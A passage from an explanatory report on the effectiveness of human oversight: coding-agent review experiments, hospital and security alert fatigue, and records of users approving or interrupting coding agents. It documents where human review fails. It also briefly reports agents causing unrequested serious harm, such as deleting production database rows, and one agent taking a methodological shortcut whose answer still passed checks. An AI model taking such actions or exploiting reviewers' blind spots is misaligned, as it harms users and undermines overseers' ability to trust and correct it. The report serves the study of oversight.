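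Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome, or 39%. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the beginner and advanced groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The defects also varied greatly in difficulty. Participants caught 9 out of 12 in the billing task but only 1 out of 12 in a task that merged overlapping class times, where the code also merged classes that followed one another without overlapping. The 39% figure therefore depends heavily on which six defects the researchers wrote.

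Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their success. They rated their confidence for 43 unresolved defects and gave a 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of them (79%). On the class-times task, average confidence was 4.08, though only one person had found the defect. Seeing their first-round results did not make participants significantly less confident in the second round.

Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat more useful when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect and missed another, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. But people who generally gave high ratings did not check more than people who gave low ones. A manager could therefore learn something when a reviewer reports being less thorough than usual, but very little from ranking reviewers by their ratings.

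### Where the checking failed

The researchers traced each of the 71 attempts step by step, using the logs, the messages to the agent and the tests that participants wrote. In 65 of them the participant did something beyond the compulsory automated checks, so a simple measure of activity would have shown "review" in over 90% of cases. The 43 failures happened at these points:

| Where the attempt stopped | Failures |
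|---|---|
| Relied on the compulsory checks alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

More than half of the failures came from people who checked without testing anything specific. Some asked the agent to check its own code or to handle "edge cases", meaning unusual inputs. This left the agent to decide what might be wrong, which was the part that needed independent judgement. Asking an agent to write tests can still help if the person understands what the tests cover and what they leave out.

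Like the Berlin students who opened the low nitrogen reading, the five people had the evidence and did not recognise it. This accounted for a large share of the errors in Berlin but a small share among the programmers, probably because the tasks differed. The Berlin students knew which readings to open, so fewer of them failed to get the evidence, whereas the programmers had to invent the decisive test.

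Participants resolved 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to make additional checks in the second round, but their checks were better. In the first round, 15 attempts produced evidence of the defect, and four of these went no further because the participant did not recognise it. In the second round, this happened in one of 20. The statistical evidence is stronger for better recognition of defects than for better choice of tests, and practice may have contributed to both.

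The classification is somewhat uncertain because somebody had to judge whether each check was generic or relevant. Two coders compared their labels on about a quarter of the material and agreed on 75% of them. Still, the approach measures whether checks were relevant, which a count of clicks does not. To use it, an auditor needs to know the defect and which test would have exposed it, which is possible with a planted error but rarely with a live one.

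### Does more time mean better review?

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Some of the extra time was a result of finding the defect, because timing continued until the participant handed over the code, and anyone who found a defect had to fix it and test the repair. The difference therefore does not show that an extra five minutes of review improves the chance of finding an error.

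The typing records give some indication of how participants spent the extra time in tasks where they resolved a defect. They went without typing for 62% of the time in those tasks, compared with 43% in tasks where they missed a defect. Given the average task durations, they typed for roughly 4.1 minutes when they resolved a defect and 3.3 minutes when they missed one, so most of the extra time was time without typing. Dissanayake and colleagues think this may reflect reading and reasoning. But a participant can also repair code by sending the agent a short request and waiting, and the wait would count as time without typing.

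Manzey and colleagues' spacecraft experiment separates cause and effect better, because timing stopped when the participant ordered a repair. People who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than those who followed it, but the two groups had spent the same time per reading on earlier faults, when the aid was right. Those who caught the error slowed down only when the data contradicted the aid, so their extra time was a response to something they had noticed. Earlier review times did not predict who would catch the error.

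A minimum review time would also have worked badly across the coding tasks. Participants spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the class-times task, where almost all missed the defect, and 6.1 minutes on the billing task, where most caught the defect. A rule requiring seven minutes would have flagged many successful billing reviews as too short while accepting many class-times reviews that missed the defect.

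Review time is still somewhat informative. Across all six tasks, including those with correct code, people tended to rate themselves as more thorough when they spent longer than they usually did. A review can also be too short for anyone to have read the material, as when someone approves a long command in four seconds. To find out how much extra time helps beyond what reading requires, an experiment would need to vary the time allowed, or record separately when the person first suspected a defect and when they finished repairing it.

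### Eyes and heartbeats

The coding study also tested whether sensors could reveal careful review directly. Participants wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures.

The link between fixations, the moments when a participant's eyes came to rest, and success was too uncertain to rely on after the researchers adjusted for time on task and other factors. Participants made about 147 fixations a minute in tasks with resolved defects and 167 in tasks with missed ones. But the 16 people who had one success and one failure made about seven more fixations a minute when they succeeded. The overall comparison apparently mixed differences between people with differences between careful and careless work.

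The heart and breathing measures did not reliably differ between correct and defective code, or between resolved and missed defects. They mostly showed participants becoming calmer over the session. The pulse sensor in the glasses was too noisy to use. These results give employers no reason to buy such sensors now for judging code review. Finer measurements might still work, because averaging over a whole task could have hidden a brief change at the moment of suspicion.

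### After a visible failure

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom said they began checking again after an AI cited an article that did not exist. The experiment let the researchers see how long such an effect might last. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, compared with 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one task with correct code came in between.

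If the effect is real, a single success was enough to undo the lesson. But the second group had only six people, and the result could have arisen because a few of them found the tasks hard. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of each task, but they call it suggestive. The paper's counts are also off by one. Its overall 40% success rate for silent defects after a visible failure implies 14 successes out of 35, but the two groups add up to 13. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18%.

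Overall, participants caught silent defects about as often after the visible failure in a round (40%) as before it (39%). This comparison is also weak, because by the second round every participant had already encountered a visible failure and seen their own results.

The effect may not always fade so quickly. In the Berlin experiment, participants kept checking more after an early failure, through 20 correct diagnoses. Their task had a fixed set of readings to open, and a habit of opening them all may be easier to keep up than thinking of a new test for each piece of code. Neither study had enough people to establish how long a failure keeps someone alert.

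### From a two-hour session to a reviewer's job

Laboratory experiments are better at showing that something can happen than at predicting how often it will happen elsewhere. The 16 people who opened all the decisive readings and still followed wrong advice are enough to show that access alone doesn't prove review. But the fact that these 36 participants missed 61% of silent defects isn't a reason to expect the same rate from paid reviewers.

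The experiments differ from a job in ways that could raise or lower the rates. Four of the six coding tasks contained a defect, whereas a reviewer of a reliable agent may see hundreds of sound commands before a bad one. One participant suspected a trap after seeing the first-round results and then checked more carefully. Paid reviewers may never learn what they missed, so they have less reason to become suspicious. The participants also knew that researchers were recording them. In the interviews about everyday use, one person described watching YouTube while a coding agent worked.

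One participant said that the tasks "felt low stakes" and did not seem worth more effort. An engineer knows her database and has more reason to check a deletion if her own team will have to repair any mistake. But she may still become complacent, since the 2010 review found complacency among experts too. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct because it had passed its tests, as some of the participants did.

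The interviews also suggest that some reduced checking is deliberate. People said they checked important work more closely and let unimportant work through, and one said the problem was discipline rather than awareness. Another said they might not notice it happening when busy. An experiment that gives everyone the same tasks with the same stakes can't show how often working reviewers choose to check less, or whether that choice is sensible given the consequences of an error.

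The experiments' main limitation is that they are short. In the flight and spacecraft simulations, people worked with the automation for about two hours. Over six months, a reviewer might learn an agent's typical mistakes and catch them faster, or she might get used to opening every command without reading it. Her workload could double, or her manager could start asking why approvals take so long. We can learn little about the effects of such changes by retesting the same student after 20 correct diagnoses.

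## Alert records from hospitals and security teams

Hospitals and corporate security teams have the longest records of people responding to automated alerts. A hospital's software can log every warning it shows doctors over a period of years, whereas laboratory sessions last a couple of hours. These records usually show how people responded, but seldom which alerts warranted a response.

### Alarms at the bedside

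Patient monitors sound an alarm when a reading such as heart rate or oxygen level leaves a set range. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) studied whether nurses at a children's hospital respond more slowly after many alarms that required no action. They put up to six cameras in each patient's room and filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours, during which 5,070 alarms sounded. Research assistants and then physicians used the recordings to judge whether each alarm was actionable, meaning that it was correct and that it led, or should have led, staff to intervene or consult a colleague. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 12.9% were actionable in intensive care and 1.0% on the general ward.

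The researchers measured how long the nurse took to enter the room or look in through a window or door after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room. They grouped these alarms by the number of non-actionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three-quarters within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three-quarters within |
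|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, nurses were consistently slower to respond after more pointless alarms. On the ward, they answered half of the alarms from the noisiest patients within 8.3 minutes, faster than for quieter patients, but left a quarter unanswered for almost an hour or longer. A manager who tracked only the median would have missed these long delays. The bottom row is the least certain because it covers only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward.

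Part of the problem was that the text message most alarms also sent to the nurse's phone gave only the room number and the word "monitor". A nurse down the corridor had to go and look to find out whether a child was wriggling or their oxygen had fallen dangerously.

The sample was too small for Bonafide and colleagues to adjust for workload or for how ill each child was. A patient who sets off 80 alarms in two hours may also have a nurse with more to do. A later, larger study covered 38 nurses and 551 hours of video. *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that 50 of the study's 11,745 alarms were actionable and that the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. A nurse who checked every alarm would have made about 234 unnecessary trips for each necessary one. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based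 on intuition* (2017) reports that the factors affecting response time included the nurse-to-patient ratio and how long the nurse had been working, so pointless alarms are unlikely to fully explain the delays.

### Reminders on a doctor's screen

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York City. The software showed them 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and diabetes tests, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

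The researchers tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One is cognitive overload, where clinicians have too much information and too little time to pick out what matters. The other is desensitisation, where they respond less to an alert the more often they have seen it.

Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders they had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no detectable difference to acceptance.

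To test desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues tracked acceptance of six new reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, probably because patients who came in later had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders is a small sample, and the paper cites an earlier trial in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

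The 30% drop could be a sign of exhaustion, but it could also occur if doctors accept a roughly fixed number of reminders per visit. Suppose a doctor sees three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.60 per visit. If a fourth reminder lowers her acceptance rate to 14%, she accepts 0.56 per visit, almost the same number. She may only have time to act on three reminders in every five visits. Or her patients may only need that many, in which case she is right to ignore the extra ones.

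Repeated warnings raise the same doubt. When clinicians had overridden a drug warning once, they overrode its repeats 99.9% of the time. A doctor who decided in March that a patient tolerates two drugs together has good reason to decide the same in June, but the log will show two overrides for one judgement. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* also found that a patient's earlier use of a painkiller strongly affected whether clinicians overrode a warning about it. They accepted the warning more often when more than 409 days had passed since the last prescription, and the paper suggests letting them "snooze" it for a year.

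### Appropriate and inappropriate overrides

An override is appropriate if the clinician has a good reason for it, such as having already ordered blood tests to watch for the drug interaction, and inappropriate if the warning should have changed her decision. Ancker and colleagues had over a million alerts, too many to review by hand, so they do not know how many overrides were mistakes.

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, covers 44 studies of drug-interaction alerts. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of alerts in the pooled results, and between 55.4% and 95.7% in individual studies. The share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. If clinicians override 800 of 1,000 alerts, about 26 of those overrides could be inappropriate, or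 more than 720. Some of this range must come from differences between drugs, hospitals and reviewers' standards, but it is too wide for anyone to infer the number of inappropriate overrides from an override rate.

Asking clinicians to give a reason for dismissing an alert has limited value. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that common reasons such as "Will monitor" revealed little about alert fatigue. A clinician may enter that phrase because they have a careful plan or because it is the easiest way to close the window.

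Following some alerts also causes harm. HealthExec's *JAMIA: High alert overrides, low adherence hinder CDS success* describes a framework by Allison McCoy and colleagues that separates successful alerts, justifiable overrides, failures to follow a sound alert, and unintended harm. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, reports that one alert made two drugs very difficult to order together and delayed urgent treatment for four patients. But almost all its studies found that alerts improved prescribing. An alert that clinicians override 80% of the time can still prevent errors when they follow it.

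### Seconds on the screen

*Alert dwell time* (McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues, 2015) introduced a measure that doesn't depend on whether the clinician accepts the alert. Dwell time is the time between a pop-up alert appearing and the clinician dismissing it. Across 25,965 alerts, the median was 8 seconds. The longest was 4,913 seconds (nearly 82 minutes), and that clinician had almost certainly gone to do something else.

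Short dwell times (the time an alert stays open) are more informative. Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, studied 1.2 million alerts at Duke University's hospitals and clinics, leaving out any that stayed open for more than ten minutes. Clinicians closed 67% of inpatient alerts and 39% of outpatient alerts in under three seconds. Whether three seconds is enough to read an alert depends on its length. At four words a second, a doctor can read "A follow-up provider has not been designated" in about two seconds. But another Duke alert, which warned that a patient had both an epidural and a blood thinner, was 26 words long and would take more than six seconds. Clinicians spent no longer on the inpatient alerts they accepted (a median of 2.2 seconds) than on those they cancelled (2.5 seconds).

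Clinicians spent a median of 5.2 seconds on patient-safety alerts, about twice as long as on other alerts. They may have taken longer because they recognised that these alerts were important, but the alerts were also rarer, possibly harder to interpret, and more likely to require a typed answer or a changed order.

Duke also introduced a new alert for uncontrolled blood pressure during the study. Its median dwell time was 10 seconds for two months, then fell to 6 seconds and stayed there. Doctors may have learned what the alert said and where to click, or they may have stopped thinking about it. Elias and colleagues could not link dwell time to changes in treatment. The drop in dwell time is compatible with the stable acceptance of new reminders in New York, since people can reach the same decision faster.

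### Security teams and the Target breach

Analysts in companies' security operations centres investigate alerts about possible intrusions into computer networks. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a 2023 survey by Vectra AI, in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them and considered 83% to be false positives. On these figures, about 3,000 alerts a day go unhandled, and about 500 of those are real if analysts choose which alerts to investigate without knowing which are genuine. However, the figures are self-reported, and Vectra AI sells security software, so it has an interest in showing that analysts are overwhelmed.

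Conklin and colleagues also cite Alahmadi et al. (2022) and Tariq et al. (2025) for the finding that analysts learn to ignore types of alert that usually have a harmless local cause. Conklin and colleagues describe how this could happen to a submarine technician whose screen lists hidden malware alongside outdated printer firmware. Some of the alerts result from how the system was installed, and they never clear. Ignoring those is sensible, but the technician may get used to ignoring the whole list.

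The 2013 breach at Target, an American retail chain, shows the harm that can follow when a team doesn't act on a genuine alert. Attackers installed malicious software on the company's payment terminals and stole the details of about 40 million cards. *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a report by US Senate committee staff that draws partly on press reports, states that Target's malware-detection system raised urgent alerts when the attackers installed software to send the stolen data out. According to the report, the security team did not respond or let the system delete the software automatically.

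Target said its team had evaluated the activity and decided it did not warrant immediate follow-up. If so, the team exercised oversight but reached the wrong conclusion. To find out why, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts the analysts had received and how many had turned out to be harmless.

### Too many alerts or too many worthless ones

People may ignore alerts because they have too many to read (overload) or because they have found that most such alerts are worthless (learned discounting). Desensitisation differs from learned discounting in that repetition alone can cause it, whatever the alert's record. The six new reminders in New York are therefore evidence against desensitisation, but doctors may still have learned which reminders were useless.

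The best evidence for overload is a review of warfarin alerts described by Ancker and colleagues, because experts judged whether the overrides were appropriate. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts the clinician received at the same time. The effect of staffing on nurses' response times and the share of alerts that security teams say they cannot deal with also point towards overload.

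Learned discounting better explains why the number of patients made no difference in New York while the share of repeats did. It also fits the Duke records, where the median clinician spent only 49 seconds a month on inpatient alerts, so reading time alone can't explain why people closed them so fast. But those records exclude drug-interaction and duplicate-order alerts, and an alert may disrupt a doctor's work beyond the seconds it takes to dismiss. One participant interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported no fatigue from ineffective alerts because staff did not rely on them.

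Doctors probably override prescribing alerts and reminders more because of learned discounting than because of overload. For security teams that get thousands of alerts a day, overload is hard to avoid even if every analyst trusts the alerts. The slower responses in the first nurse study fit either explanation, because a nurse whose patient sets off many pointless alarms is interrupted more often and has more reason to doubt the next alarm.

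Overload and discounting need different remedies because overload depends on the number of alerts, while discounting depends on the share that are genuine. Suppose a security team receives 1,000 alerts a day, of which 20 are genuine. If it doubles its staff, each analyst has half as many to read, but 98% are still false, so an analyst who has stopped believing them has no reason to start again. If the team instead removes 900 alerts it knows to be harmless, 20 of the remaining 100 are genuine, and both problems ease. Adding more evidence to each alert helps analysts recognise the genuine ones but gives an overloaded team more to read.

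To reduce overload, Conklin and colleagues propose estimating how busy an operator is and holding back low-value alerts during demanding periods. They have not yet tested this. They recognise that it could make operators complacent about whatever the system handles alone, so they would keep the withheld alerts for audit and require people to review a sample of them.

### What happened when hospitals removed alerts

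In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore stopped showing drug-interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept the severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares the five months before and after the change. The share of medication orders that triggered any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. To see how clinicians responded to each type of alert, the researchers analysed orders that triggered only one:

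| Type of alert | Alerts before | Accepted before | Alerts after | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 19,217 | 2.1% | 4,461 | 3.9% |
| Duplicate order | 18,544 | 7.7% | 23,290 | 7.7% |
| Drug allergy | 2,274 | 21.4% | 2,199 | 17.9% |

The acceptance rate for interaction alerts rose from 2.1% to 3.9% after the intermediate alerts were removed, but clinicians may not have become more attentive. They could have accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and about 1.5% of intermediate ones all along, which would also give the earlier average. Removing the intermediate alerts would then have raised the rate without any change in how clinicians treated severe ones. The hospital couldn't check this because it couldn't separate the two kinds in its earlier records. The number of interaction alerts that clinicians accepted fell from 398 to 175, but the records don't show whether the lost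 acceptances would have prevented any harm to patients.

The other types of alert provide a better test of overload. If the number of interaction alerts had been overloading clinicians, they should have accepted more of the other alerts once there were fewer interaction alerts. Instead, their acceptance of duplicate-order alerts did not change, and their acceptance of allergy alerts fell slightly. This is evidence against overload at Bayview, but it is not decisive, because one order in six still triggered an alert and the mix of orders with a single alert changed. Some of those orders would previously have triggered an intermediate interaction alert as well.

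*Optimization of drug–drug interaction alert rules* (Simpao, Ahumada and Desai, 2015) describes a children's hospital that removed clinically irrelevant interaction alerts. According to Ancker and colleagues, the share of alerts that pharmacists there overrode fell from 93% to 86%. Removing the alerts could explain this drop even if pharmacists treated the remaining ones as before. If pharmacists override 930 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital removes 500 that they always override, they will override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%. The Bayview paper notes that other hospitals that cut alerts saw no change in the acceptance rate.

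Removing useless alerts spares people interruptions, which may be reason enough to do it. To find out whether it also makes people more attentive, a hospital would have to compare how clinicians respond to the same severe alerts before and after the change, and have experts judge which of those alerts the clinicians should have accepted.

### Reading a log without knowing which alerts were right

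Without such judgements, dwell time, like review time, can sometimes rule out careful reading but can't prove it. Comparisons work best for the same alert over time, because the text length and number of clicks stay the same. Even then, a fall in dwell time could reflect practice or inattention, as with the blood-pressure alert at Duke.

The override rate shows how often an alert changes what people do. An alert that clinicians override 99.9% of the time is not working as a safeguard. But the rate counts correct and mistaken overrides together, so it cannot show whether the alert or the clinicians' behavior needs to change. Approval prompts from AI agents produce the same two measures, with the same ambiguity.

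Elias and colleagues suggest that hospitals consider turning off alerts that clinicians routinely close in under two seconds. This is reasonable for paperwork reminders, but clinicians could close a warning about a rare and deadly interaction just as quickly if it were usually a false alarm, so someone should review a sample of cases before switching it off. Managers may also be slow to look for alerts that nobody uses. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* found that administrators considered an alert successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or react to safety events, whereas clinicians wanted it to change care.

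Logs are more useful if they also record what people do next. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked 616 alerts that primary care doctors had opened. Doctors went straight to the patient's record after 33.8% of all the alerts and after 54.8% of those that recommended a medication. Opening the record is better evidence of engagement than leaving the alert on the screen, though a doctor may rightly do nothing more after an alert that only provides information.

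Experts can judge alerts afterwards, though it takes work. In the first nurse study, physicians checked the assistants' verdicts on 4,674 alarms and needed another reviewer for only 54. A hospital or security team could have experts judge a few hundred alerts the same way, drawn at random from both those that staff accepted and those they dismissed.

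## Usage records of people who supervise AI agents

Software that runs AI agents keeps logs much like those of a hospital's alert system. It records which actions people approved, which they rejected and when they stopped the agent. The largest published records come from Anthropic, an AI company whose coding agent, Claude Code, writes and runs software on a programmer's computer. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file.

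### What a 97% approval rate covers

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts and warned of approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. By these figures, the rejection rate fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, newer models may have proposed fewer commands worth rejecting, or the two figures may cover different groups of users.

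Anthropic considers a 97% approval rate high enough to suggest that many users approve by reflex, though it adds that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The rate alone can't show whether users approve by reflex, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 3% deserved rejection. Better evidence comes from a test in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted among their prompts. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it announces in the August article that "auto mode" is becoming the default on several plans. In this mode, an automated classifier checks the agent's actions in place of the user.

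Claude Code can describe what it intends to do before it starts, and users reject 39% of these plans, 13 times the rate for commands. This suggests that they don't approve everything they are shown. But a user can reject a plan without finding an error in it, for example because she prefers another design, so the gap in rejection rates doesn't measure how much more carefully people read plans than commands, if they do at all.

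The approval rate leaves out every command that users have told the software not to ask about. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% have rules that are nearly as permissive. For example, a rule that allows every command beginning with "python" lets the agent run any Python program, including one that deletes files. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

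Suppose an agent issues 1,000 commands. A rule lets 800 run without the user's approval, and she approves 194 of the other 200. Her approval rate is 97%, but she had the chance to review only a fifth of the commands. To measure her access frequency, her employer has to use all 1,000 commands as the denominator.

Anthropic also compared how often agents caused serious harm under manual approval and in auto mode. It had a model grade sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, judging how much harm the agent had done and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

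These are shares of flagged sessions, so the comparison depends on how often the safety systems flag each kind. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the rate across all sessions would be slightly lower for manual approval, at 0.063% compared with 0.072% for auto mode. People may also choose manual approval for their riskiest work. It is safer to conclude only that some serious harm gets past manual approval.

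### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how supervision changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

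The most experienced users are an unusual group. The data covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published its findings on 18 February 2026. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions had therefore averaged about five a day. People who disliked the tool had probably left by then, so the rise may partly reflect who stays. But heavy use is common. Anthropic later reported that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, which is enough time to form habits.

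Experienced users may have stopped checking after seeing hundreds of good results, or they may have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. Anthropic favours the second explanation and takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of "some form of active monitoring". The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a less positive account of the same figures, in which experienced users grant agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit, because the interruption rate nearly doubled but rose by only four turns in every hundred.

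Interruptions could rise even if nobody became more watchful. In manual mode, a user can reject a command at the prompt, so she has little need to interrupt, but with automatic approval she can stop a command only by interrupting. If users interrupted 1% of turns in manual mode and 21% in automatic mode, regardless of experience, an increase in the share of automatic turns from 20% to 40% would raise the overall interruption rate from 5% to 9%, the same increase that Anthropic found. These rates are hypothetical, but a smaller gap between the modes would still explain part of the rise.

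The averages could also combine two kinds of user. If half of the experienced users interrupted 18% of turns and the other half never interrupted, the average would still be 9%. Anthropic published separate curves for automatic approval and interruption, so readers can't tell whether the people who approve automatically are the ones who interrupt.

Users often interrupt agents for reasons other than catching mistakes. Anthropic had its model sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14%, users had enough help already or wanted to take the next step themselves. If the same mix applies to experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns.

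Watching for trouble also works only if the user notices it in time. The median turn lasts 45 seconds, and at the peak, one turn in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes. A user can stop a long, misguided rewrite halfway through, but a command that deletes a table may finish before she has read it. Watching can't replace prior approval for irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that these make up 0.8% of actions by agents that other companies build on its models, or about 8,000 in its sample of nearly a million.

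The records therefore support the claim that experienced users supervise differently, but not that they supervise just as effectively. To test that, Anthropic would have to find automatic sessions in which the agent went wrong and measure how often and how quickly users stopped it.

### When people review only the finished code

Some teams that use auto mode have moved human review to the end of the process. At the software company Adobe, agents build and check web pages, then engineers receive finished pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone reviews before merging. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopt auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. These teams may already have been busier. But if a team's output grows by 25% and its reviewers work the same hours, each pull request gets 20% less review time. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid,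 O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways such systems can fail.

Code-hosting platforms record how long a pull request stayed open, who commented and whether anyone later reverted the change. A merge without comment may mean that nobody read the code, that the code was good, or that the reviewer discussed it with its author in person. Comments are weak evidence of careful review, because a reviewer who wants to look busy can ask for a different variable name. Reverts are more useful because they show that someone found a fault after approval. But few reverts could mean that nobody has found the faults yet, and teams often fix a mistake with a new change instead of reverting the old one.

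### Eight tutors and 2,493 chats

Researchers can rarely tell from logs why reviewers lose interest. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) looked for reasons by following eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The course gave its 159 students an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymised chats a week and write feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. For all eight tutors, the quota comes to 480 reviews over 12 weeks. The students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant, so if each review covered one interaction, tutors who did the minimum would have left about four in five unread.

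Tutors mostly found the workload manageable and felt free to do the work in their own way. They complained that it was repetitive, and one eventually no longer wanted to read the chats. They also didn't know whether their feedback made any difference. For the first two months it made none, because the lecturer wanted to establish the feedback's quality before letting it affect students. The assistant changed only once, in week nine, when the researchers rewrote its instructions to reflect what the tutors had said. The tutors therefore had very little of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power.

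The reviewers also lacked a standard to judge by. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one chat and its opposite as a problem in another. Faas and colleagues argue that no interface can fix this, because somebody has to decide what the assistant should do. Until then, reviewers have no agreed set of errors to catch, so nobody can calculate a hit rate.

In the final weeks, the tutors could filter chats by features such as length, and they liked being able to pick the interesting ones. Choosing chats may help them stay attentive, but it could leave the dull ones unread, and a wrong answer in a dull chat harms a student just as much.

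The study relied on workshops, meetings and questionnaires, so it can't show how many faults the tutors missed. It does show some engagement that an access log would not have recorded. Tutors were already sharing anonymised chats with each other through private channels before the researchers added a page for this. An access log also couldn't distinguish a bored tutor from a keen one if both opened the five chats in their weekly quota.

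### The right number by the wrong method

A person can open the right material and still miss a fault in how the agent produced it. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 study by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged the speed of each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team discovered the shortcut only when it traced the agent's steps.

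In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher's quick first check was a plot of the left and right front legs over two seconds. The two lines should alternate, and if they don't, something has gone wrong. A researcher can learn more from a glance at this plot than from several minutes reading the agent's code, but can still miss some errors. For example, the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the plot will still look right.

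Reading everything agents write is seldom practical. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents worked out which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart, a question with a two-word answer. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take a reviewer half an hour to read at four words a second.

This is fieldwork with people whose job is to find out how agents fail, so it can't show how carefully most scientists check.

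### What each signal can support

Mitchell and colleagues list several ways to monitor whether reviewers are still engaged. Some track review time and disagreement with the agent. These draw on earlier research, including the study of alerts at New York health centres, but the paper doesn't test them on people who review agents. The researchers also propose two new, untested measures. One tracks whether reviewers ask for more evidence when the stakes rise, and the other tracks whether the agent's writing style changes as the reviewer tires.

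The table covers their measures of the reviewer's behaviour, along with access frequency and interruptions.

| Signal | What a bad value suggests | Innocent explanation | How a disengaged reviewer gets a good value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access frequency | Low: she doesn't see the agent's work | The agent does little, or she discusses cases outside the tool | Opens every item and reads none |
| Review time | Very short: she can't have read the item | She recognises the command, or one plot tells her enough | Leaves the page open while doing something else |
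| Growth of review time with complexity | None: every item gets the same glance | The long items are repetitive | Waits longer before approving long items |
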